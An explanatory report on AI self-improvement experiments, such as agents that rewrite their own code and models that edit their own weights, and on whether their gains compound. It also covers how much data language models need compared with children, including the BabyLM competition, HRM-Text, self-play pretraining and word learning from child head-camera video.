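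In the outer loop, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested each set on three fine-tuned copies of the model, which required 750 fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two H100 chips. They then trained the model to write notes like the ones that led to the best answers for each passage. They used the fine-tuned copies only to score the notes, so the model got better at writing notes with each round but did not retain the facts in the passages.

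| What a 7-billion-parameter model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and its own notes, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

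With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from having notes at all, and the outer loop added only 2.8 points. On single passages, the untrained model reached 49.4% when prompted to rewrite each passage in several ways, more than the trained model reached with the standard prompt. One round of the outer loop raised this to 55.3%, and a second to 55.6%. With three of the five prompts tested, the second round added less than a point or lowered the score.

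SEAL also chose training settings for a small model on puzzles from the original ARC-AGI. The model solved the puzzle in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The test was very small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL, however, can choose only its training data and a few settings. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage, so it can't train its note-writing on ordinary text. When Zweiger and colleagues applied successive updates to the same model, with nothing to prevent forgetting, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

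### Code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its system is a coding agent that edits its own program and then tests the new version on programming problems. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes.

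The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring were more likely to be picked, but any agent could be. The parent examined records of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

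Keeping weaker agents means that a change that lowers performance at first can still lead to a better agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than the version before them. Over the run, the agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace exact pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use another model to choose the best one.

The best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new tools also helped other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench but o3-mini only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its improvements were not all specific to SWE-bench. A single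 SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Some of this improvement would have happened without self-improvement. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects results from comparison runs that Zhang and colleagues published. When the original agent made all the modifications, the best score was 39%. When each agent could build only on the latest version, with no archive, the best score was 23%. So the original agent's edits could account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and the other 11 came from letting improved agents do the editing. This is the best evidence in this section that a system can get better at improving itself, but it is not conclusive, because the scores come from at most 200 problems and a search like this depends partly on luck.

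Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the archive or how the software picked parents. They also assumed that an agent that programs better is better at modifying itself. This assumption is reasonable for a coding agent, but a system that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own code as a result.

Several successors address these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while it works on a problem. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), later rounds reuse written lessons about earlier failures, such as missing files and wrong assumptions about the environment.

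*Hyperagents* (2026) is probably the most ambitious successor, because it lets a system rewrite its improvement procedure. It combines the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes modifications in one program, and the system can edit both. In the first section's notation, the system can change part of U, the procedure that turns experience into changes, as well as what the harness retains. This also makes the method less dependent on programming skill, since a system for another kind of task can work directly on how it improves itself.

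### Weights: GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. The model often got stuck repeating itself. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report on the work, Astra studied the model's weights and its answers to practice problems, without further training. It traced the repetition to a single direction, or pattern of activity, in two layers, then changed 131,072 of the model's about 800 million weights.

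On the mathematics test MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra had not taught the model any mathematics. When the MIT team tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, it produced no significant improvement. That model made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which had no single cause to remove.

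According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people made such edits. Astra also edited only models thousands of times smaller than itself.

### Weights: a model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to edit its own weights. In each session, the model received graded answers to practice problems. It could read and change its weights with Python code and run the edited version up to 20 times, but the software blocked ordinary training.

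One successful edit used this formula on two matrices in an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

Here W is a matrix that produces part of the layer's output, and u is a direction that the model found by comparing finished answers with ones that ran out of space. The edit shrinks the output's component along u by 5%. If the output were (10, 4) and u pointed along the first coordinate, the new output would be (9.5, 4). Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

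Fan and colleagues then let the model check its edit on reserved practice problems before submitting or withdrawing it. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The Rio Times reports gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points from the three submitted edits, the first of which was not statistically significant. The best edit, which added 0.5 to the same setting in every layer of one type, raised accuracy to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by late November.

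The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The repair raised the share of problems the copy solved from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. The model found the right matrix by itself, but the damage was conspicuous. The matrix's largest weight was 1,397 times its median, and no other matrix the model examined had a ratio above about 162. The undamaged model also did all the diagnosis, so the damaged copy did not have to repair itself.

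Smaller models failed. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion versions added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. They also observe that the largest model stood out mainly for how well it tested its edits, and software can do that testing for a smaller model.

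### A small model that keeps editing itself

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra had repaired. The model picks a group of weights from a list, sees some of their values and proposes a simple change, such as multiplying a block by a number. A separate program tests each change on practice questions and keeps it if the number of correct answers rises enough. The edited model then proposes the next change, a step that Fan and colleagues left out.

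In the best runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One edit that changed only 16 numbers more than tripled the MATH-500 score.

The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When the list was in layer order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer, which happened to contain some very useful weights to change. Its explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice question. With the list in random order, random proposals did as well as the model on GSM8K (32.8% against 31.9%). On MATH-500, random proposals found no improvement in the same number of tries, while the model reached 17.3%. The ordered list produced the best results, but Ling and colleagues did not test random proposals with it, so chance may explain more of the success than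 this comparison suggests.

The researchers chose some runs in advance and reported them whatever the outcome, to see what happens in an ordinary run. On GSM8K, these runs gained little after the fourth round of continued editing, and the best run fell from 53.3% to 51.6% by the eighth. On MATH-500, over a further eight rounds, one run gained three points, another ended where it started, and a third fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

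### Why small gains need not compound

The systems differ in what they can change, but also in what each round inherits from the last.

| System | What it can change | What judges a change | What the next round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its training text and some training settings | Questions with known answers | A model that writes better notes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and working methods | Programming benchmarks | Any agent in the archive |
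| Qwen3.5-27B, by Fan and colleagues | Most of its weights | Its own tests and a check on reserved problems | The original weights |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, by Ling and colleagues | Most of its weights, through simple operations | Practice questions with known answers | The edited weights |

Suppose an index of a system's ability starts at 100 and has no upper limit. The first round of self-improvement adds 6 points. What happens later depends on how the next gain relates to the last:

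| Rounds | Restart from the original each time | Each gain half the last | Add 6 points each round | Multiply by 1.06 each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 112.4 |
| 10 | 106 | 112 | 160 | 179 |
| 50 | 106 | 112 | 400 | 1,842 |

Gains compound only in the last column, where each is 6% of current ability, so a more capable system makes larger improvements. After two rounds, that system is 0.4 points ahead of one that gains a fixed amount each round, a difference far too small for most experiments to detect. A few successful rounds therefore can't show that a system's improvement will accelerate.

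Fan and colleagues' sessions resemble the first column. Each of their three edits started from 57.2% accuracy, and the best reached 63.8%. If the three gains had added up, accuracy would have reached 68.3%, but nobody knows whether the edits would work together, since they may correct some of the same answers. Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use only rose, but three independent edits with different gains would come in rising order one time in six by chance.

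Each improvement also leaves fewer problems for later ones to fix. The original Qwen3.5-0.8B failed to finish about 90% of its answers, and almost all the answers that an edit corrected were ones it had left unfinished. Once a model stops repeating itself, further gains have to come from better mathematics, which may require a different kind of change. Similarly, a coding agent that has learned to edit single lines can't gain from learning it again. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that returns must diminish as long as the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed. He thinks rewriting the harness could enlarge that set even if the model is frozen, though the model would still eventually limit the gains. He proposes an experiment to test this but did not run it.

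A fixed evaluator makes small gains harder to find. On 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many problems. An evaluator that is too lenient can also accept harmful changes that scored well by luck. Ling and colleagues at first accepted any edit that gained one answer across 64 practice questions without doing worse on either half. Accuracy on separate questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. A benchmark also can't measure improvement in abilities it doesn't test, or progress beyond a perfect score.

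Even when gains carry over, a system that gets better at its task may not get better at improving itself. The clearest test is to compare an improved editor with the original under otherwise equal conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50% with improved editors and 39% with the original. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, the edited model was on average no better as an editor than a frozen copy of the original. The results probably differ because different things improved. Better code-editing tools directly help an agent make the next change to its own code. Ling and colleagues' edits mostly stopped the model from repeating itself while reasoning, but the model proposed its edits with reasoning switched off.

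## How much text a language model needs compared with a child

Nearly every system described so far started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. A child learns to talk from fewer than 100 million words. By that count, one small recent model needed about 270,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, although the two don't start out the same or end up knowing the same things. In small experiments, researchers have cut the text a model needs about fourfold by using more computation. Much larger reductions have so far relied on text written by bigger models. A model trained on no human text learns general patterns but no facts.

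### The arithmetic

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. Its organisers started from estimates that a child hears two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. They rounded the upper figure up to 100 million.

For the model's side, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, list the training data of several recent models. The largest figure is 36 trillion tokens, for Qwen3.5 2B, a model with two billion weights. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words:

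27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000

A person who heard seven million words a year would need almost four million years to hear that many. The total is about 1.1 million times the 24 million words that a child at the low end of the estimates has heard by age 12.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio counts only words, but a child learns from much more. Evolution has shaped the child's brain over millions of years, and nobody knows how much text that inheritance is worth. The child can also see and touch the things that people are talking about (the next section covers the argument from visual data). And people respond to what the child says, whereas web text doesn't adjust to a model's mistakes. If a toddler points at a goat and says "dog", someone supplies the right word when it is most useful.

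The model also learns far more from its text than a child does. It can write Python, summarise a contract and explain organic chemistry in several languages, which no twelve-year-old can do. Most of the 36 trillion tokens have little to do with learning to hold a conversation in English, so the ratio greatly exaggerates how much text a model needs for that skill.

Other omissions make the model look more efficient than it is. Children speak fluently long before they are 12, and counting only the 10 to 35 million words a five-year-old has heard raises the ratio to between 770,000 and 2.7 million. Much of what a child hears is also fragmentary or meant for someone else, whereas a lot of written text has been edited. The model also inherits a design and training settings that people chose after years of experiments on other text.

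A fairer test is to give a model only as much text as a child gets and see what it can learn.

### BabyLM: training on a child's share of text

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 competition. The competition's main category allows 100 million words of text, and a smaller one allows 10 million. Teams can use their own text or a supplied collection, which includes 29 million words of speech to children, as well as children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopaedia articles. In 2025 the organisers also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the full allowance, because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

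One test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Others test whether the model can keep track of objects moved between boxes, or whether it forms the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed" the way people do. The organisers fine-tune the model on examples before testing it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

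The table shows average scores on the language tasks. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner for language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

With 10 million words, GPT-BERT did better than GPT-2 did with 100 million. At this scale, a better training method improved results more than a tenfold increase in text did. But the 2025 winner in the smaller category beat GPT-BERT by only a point, using a method that concentrates on hidden words the model predicts poorly. In the main category, no 2025 entry beat GPT-BERT.

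Some models trained on 100 million words match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, so the amount of language a child encounters is enough to learn much of that grammar. These models still score below people on GLUE. Charpentier and colleagues also cite a finding by Askari and colleagues that such models are much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

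The models also lack robust in-context learning, so the organisers still fine-tune them for GLUE. According to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite, the necessary mechanisms develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, equivalent to at least 19 times the 100-million-word limit. The fast learning within a session described earlier may therefore depend on extensive prior training.

Attempts to give language models a child's other advantages have not helped much so far. In one category, a larger model could correct or score the learner's writing, but the entries generally did worse than those in the main text-only category. In the category that combined text with images, the only entry scored below the organisers' own models.

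Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first BabyLM competition that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from the amount of text a human encounters, but not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that with so little data, a model's built-in tendencies dominate the result. A good score may therefore reflect the design people chose as much as what can be learned from the text. The results are mostly limited to English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category for the 2026 competition that includes Dutch and Chinese.

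### Using computation to save text

Developers have a practical reason to use text more efficiently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pre-training quadruples each year. They asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

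The obvious approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *q0* (2026) recounts that Muennighoff and colleagues found up to about four passes to be nearly as good as new text. After that, the benefit shrinks, and eventually the model overfits, memorising accidental details of its text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Overfitting is worse in larger models. Kim and colleagues found that, with 200 million tokens of web text, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

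The first remedy is stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, the pull towards zero mentioned earlier, at about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models then did better again, and the loss on new text followed a simple formula:

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of weights in billions. A model with 300 million weights has a predicted loss of 3.60, and one with 1.4 billion has 3.47. No single model trained this way should get below 3.43, however large it is.

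Ensembles can go lower. An ensemble averages the predictions of models trained separately on the same text from different random starting points. Suppose the next word is "river". One model gives "river" 40%, "road" 50% and "rope" 10%, and another gives "river" 40%, "road" 10% and "rope" 50%. Each would choose a wrong word. Averaging their predictions by Kim and colleagues' method gives "river" 47% and the others 26% each, because the models agree on "river" but favor different wrong words. In the experiments, three models of 300 million weights together did better than the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size.

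Kim and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, that the loss could fall to 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary training. A model with a loss of 3.75 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.17 would reduce that number to 24.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia. They then trained a 300-million-weight model on the originals and the rewrites. Joining each original and all its rewrites into one long "megadoc" helped more than keeping them separate. The best method instead split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece follows from what came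 before.

The next table shows how many times more original text the comparison method would need to match each result. All figures are for 200 million tokens of original text.

| Method | Compared with | Saving measured | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one 1.4-billion-weight model | Best ordinary training | 2.09× | 2.29× |
| Ensemble of five such models | Best ordinary training | 3.75× | 5.17× |
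| 32 separate rewrites per document | One 300-million-weight model with tuned weight decay | 1.48× | Not given |
| 32 rewrites joined into a megadoc | Same | 1.64× | Not given |
| Megadoc with inserted explanations | Same | 1.80× | Not given |

The 2025 paper's headline figure is 5.17×, but the models the team actually trained achieved a saving of 3.75×. The team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expects the savings to persist with more text. That expectation remains a guess, because 1.6 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what commercial models use. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also reports significant gains from ensembles trained on 100 million tokens.

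Running five models to get these savings takes five times as much computation as running one. However, Kim and colleagues kept 83% of an ensemble's benefit by training a single small model on text that eight models had generated together. *q0* uses snapshots from different points in one training run in an attempt to avoid separate runs.

Ensembles also worked in a more practical test, in which Kim and colleagues further trained an existing Llama model with three billion weights on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings averaged 39.2%. Because the original model had already trained on trillions of tokens, this shows that an experienced model can learn more from a specialised collection, but it doesn't show that a new model could.

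The megadoc results raise a similar problem. Llama 3.1 8B, which produced the rewrites, had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, and some of its knowledge may have leaked into them. If the rewrites were all of average length, the 32 versions add up to about 3.7 billion tokens, so the learner also had much more text to read than the original. Kim and colleagues reply that a larger learner benefited even more from the same rewrites, which would be surprising if the rewriter were simply passing on its knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites.

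### HRM-Text: 900 times fewer tokens

The company Sapient Intelligence trained HRM-Text, a model with one billion weights, on 40 billion unique tokens in under two days for about $1,500. Wang and colleagues say it competes with models trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens. HRM-Text still trained on about 300 times as many words as BabyLM allows.

The model differs from an ordinary language model in its design and training. One part of the network updates three times for each update of a slower part, and this cycle runs twice before the model predicts a token. All the training text consists of instructions and responses. The model learns to predict only the responses, and it can process the whole instruction at once instead of strictly from left to right.

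The table compares it with three models from other developers and with an ordinary network (a transformer) that Wang and colleagues trained on the same kind of data with the same amount of computation. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic.

| Model | Tokens processed | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
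| HRM-Text 1B | 60 billion | 60.7% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| Transformer 1B, with the new training method | 170 billion | 53.2% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 58.0% | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 trillion | 64.5% | 53.0% | 30.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 65.8% | 75.5% | 71.5% |

The factor of 900 comes from dividing Qwen's 36 trillion tokens by HRM-Text's 40 billion. But HRM-Text trained on some of its text more than once and processed 60 billion tokens in all, which makes the ratio 600.

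A more serious problem is that larger models wrote at least part of the collection the text was sampled from. The collection held 176.5 billion tokens, about 139 billion of them in a group dominated by FLAN and Tasksource, which turn existing datasets into instructions with answers. Wang and colleagues label much of the rest as synthetic, including rewritten Wikipedia knowledge, textbook exercises and most of the mathematics. OpenMathInstruct 2, one of the mathematics sets, contains solutions by Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Two other sets came with long reasoning traces, mostly from models trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues removed the traces but kept the answers.

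HRM-Text therefore benefited from what other models had already learned from trillions of tokens, so the result doesn't show that a model could reach these scores from 40 billion tokens of ordinary human text. Children also benefit from what their teachers have learned, though, and the reliance on other models may not matter to a developer that already owns a large one.

The model had also trained on questions similar to those in some of the tests, because FLAN includes questions from the training portions of several benchmarks. DROP is one of them, which probably helps explain why HRM-Text scored so far above Qwen there. Wang and colleagues separately checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. About 31% of the DROP questions overlapped heavily with it, and the model scored 85.5% on these, compared with 81.1% on questions without overlap. Leaks therefore made little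 difference, but the check doesn't measure the benefit of training on similar questions.

The unusual design seems to matter less than the data and training method. The ordinary transformer scored 48.4% on GSM8K when trained in the usual way on whole instruction–response pairs. The new training method raised this to 75.1%, and the new design added 9.4 points. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* had similarly found that the two-speed design of an earlier puzzle-solving version did little better than a transformer of similar size.

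### Self-play: no human text at all

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks together, both starting from random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs each program to produce a sequence of bytes, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting the next byte. For example, one program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

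Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for producing useful practice material. A sequence gets a reward if learning from it would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Noise and sequences the learner has already mastered receive almost no reward. Rewarding difficulty alone would fail because random bytes are as hard to predict as possible but teach the learner nothing. Within 512 rounds, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. A random sample of 164 million programs contained none of these.

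The learner then had to predict human text, code, images, speech and music without any training on them. Its predictions improved steadily as the team used more computation for self-play. It also learned simple tasks from examples in its context, which shows that simple in-context learning can develop without human text. It reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing a string and at recalling which items were paired. It also learned to add binary numbers, getting the lower digits right after about four examples and the higher ones after about eight.

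What transfers is knowledge of patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting. Facts can't transfer, because nothing in a self-generated sequence reveals the capital of France or what "capital" means. Cowsik and colleagues express this by splitting the usual formula for a model's loss into separate terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is again the size of the model. D_c is the amount of information the model has about the particular world that produced the text, and D_u is its experience of patterns that occur in many kinds of data. Self-play increases only D_u, so the B term stays the same however long training runs. The loss on English text can keep falling for a while, but it levels off higher than it would with English training data.

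The team did use some natural data to choose training settings, by checking which ones gave better predictions on web text and DNA, but the networks never trained on either. For text and code, sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play. Training with "zero data" could still involve a lot of practice, with up to 34 billion tokens of self-generated material in a run. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights.

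Self-play might still reduce how much human text a model needs, if the model learned general patterns first and facts afterwards. Cowsik and colleagues suggest combining self-play with ordinary pre-training, but they did not test this. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that spare computation could be used for regularisation or ensembles instead of for training on artificial data first.

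### Learning from a thousand puzzles

Researchers can use ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set of ARC puzzles, to study how models learn from little data without language. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer known as mvakde, describes training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles and scored 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

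The training material included the worked examples that come with each evaluation puzzle, but not the answers. Some critics called this training on the test. mvakde replies that anyone who attempts a puzzle sees its examples, but accepts that learning from all the evaluation puzzles at once is less realistic. When the model trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%, so more than half of its success depended on ideas shared between puzzles.

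People also supplied some of the model's knowledge. The software made extra copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and rotating or reflecting the grids, which in effect trained the model to treat these changes as usually unimportant. mvakde dislikes this shortcut and hopes to remove it. The model also received each cell's position in a form suited to grids, and its score dropped to 24% without that.

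In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8Programs reports a similar model with 50 million weights. After training on three billion tokens, it solved only 9% of the same evaluation puzzles. After further training at test time and a vote among 128 attempts, it solved 47.75% with two guesses per puzzle. Most of its score therefore came from the training and voting it did once it had the new puzzles.

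## Learning from video, and the weakness of machine vision

Measured by words alone, a child learns far more efficiently than a language model. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that counting only words leaves out most of what a child learns from, because a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about as many bytes as the largest models read as text. Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, but researchers have tested the idea more directly by training models on video from cameras that children wore. The models learned the names of common objects, but they did much better when their vision systems were trained on 1.7 billion internet images than on the children's video alone. The best commercial models of autumn 2026 still make elementary mistakes about pictures, and extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text.

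### LeCun's byte count

Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes the calculation. A big language model trains on about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the bandwidth of the optic nerve at about one megabyte per second:

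16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes = 57.6 trillion bytes

He rounds this up to 100 trillion. His figure for text is about right for 2026. Qwen3.5 2B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 144 trillion bytes at roughly four bytes per token.

The figure for vision is much less certain. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an older version of the argument, in which each eye has a million nerve fibres and each fibre carries ten bytes per second. On these figures, the two eyes deliver 20 megabytes per second, and the child has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest models. In the newer version, the two totals are about equal. Other estimates for the optic nerve, of 1 to 10 megabits per second, would give the child between 7 and 72 trillion bytes. The estimates for the same four years therefore range from 7 trillion to more than 1,000 trillion bytes.

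Even an exact total would be a poor measure of how much there was to learn. An English word takes about six bytes, so the 100 million words a child might hear by age 12 come to 600 million bytes. By LeCun's count, the eyes take in that much in ten minutes, even when looking at a blank wall. Ordinary scenes also change little from one second to the next, so most of the bytes repeat earlier ones.

According to Le's notes, LeCun considers this repetition an advantage. A model can learn from unlabelled data by predicting one part of it from another, which works only if the parts are related. If a chair hides one leg of a table, the other three legs help predict it, whereas nothing helps predict random noise. This is a good reason to think models can learn from video. But a model still learns less from the hundredth hour of video of the same kitchen than from the first, even though a byte count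 weights them equally.

Children born blind also learn to talk, so language doesn't require eyesight. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports LeCun's answer that touch supplies the data instead. His main claim is that text is too narrow and scarce a source for learning how the world works. Blind children's fluency doesn't refute that, but it does make it doubtful that visual data explains why children need so few words to learn a language.

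We can compare how efficiently children and AI models learn by training a model on what a child sees and hears, then testing what it has learned. This is a fairer test than counting bytes. By that count, a four-year-old has used about as much data as a language model, so children would not be especially efficient learners.

### One child's view

The best-known test is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, which Vong, Wang and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They trained a model on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a later benchmark for this kind of learning.

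The model turns each video frame and the words spoken at that moment into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when the frame and the words occurred together, and less similar when they did not. Suppose the child hears "ball" while looking at a ball on a sofa, then at a ball beside a cat, then at a ball in the garden. Only the ball appears every time, so the numbers for "ball" move closest to those for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

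In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing would score 25%. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as robust evidence that the model had linked words to objects. The model could match words to frames from the child's own recordings and to photographs of objects from an unrelated collection, so it had generalised to some extent beyond one family's toys and furniture.

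*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) then used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data, from three children. Frank and colleagues report that the result still held, but that accuracy varied between sets of recordings.

### Forty times as much video

Frank and colleagues had 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, 40 times as much as the 2024 study. They also separated learning to see objects from learning what people call them, which a child does together. They trained the vision part of the model first, froze it, and then trained the model to learn words from the children's video. One version of the vision part was trained on 1.7 billion internet images, and another only on about 9.7 million frames from the children's cameras.

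The best model with vision trained on internet images chose the right picture 81.6% of the time on a test of 60 common objects. Models whose vision was trained on the children's video beat chance but scored far lower at every amount of data. More video improved word learning but did not make up for weaker vision.

The successful model had a large advantage over any child. At one image per second, a child would need about 472,000 hours, or 118 years of waking life, to see the 1.7 billion images. The images were also curated and far more varied than successive frames from one living room. The 81.6% therefore measures how many words a model can learn from a child's experience once it can already see well, but doesn't show how a model could learn to see from that experience.

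The weaker vision could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, and fell behind only when the model had to learn words from cluttered home video. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites earlier studies as evidence that models learn good visual representations from a child's view. Both findings can be true, because recognising a cup in a clean photograph is easier than working out which of twenty things on a kitchen table someone has just called a cup. The model with internet vision might have done better only because the internet images resembled the test photographs, so Frank and colleagues made another test from children's video that they had held back, and that model still did better.

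Most of the speech in the recordings was no help because it didn't refer to anything visible. A parent may say "we're late for Grandma" while the child is looking at a shoe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, judged that the utterance referred to something visible in only 10% of the pairs of frames and utterances, and comparison with human ratings suggests that the true share is about 16%. Training on only that 10% raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%, and training on only the remaining pairs lowered it sharply.

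A learner that knows which remarks refer to the scene in front of it therefore needs far less data. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, and the more sensitive ones tend to learn words faster. Frank and colleagues' model lacked this ability, so they used Gemini to select the useful pairs. They suggest that future models could learn to do this themselves.

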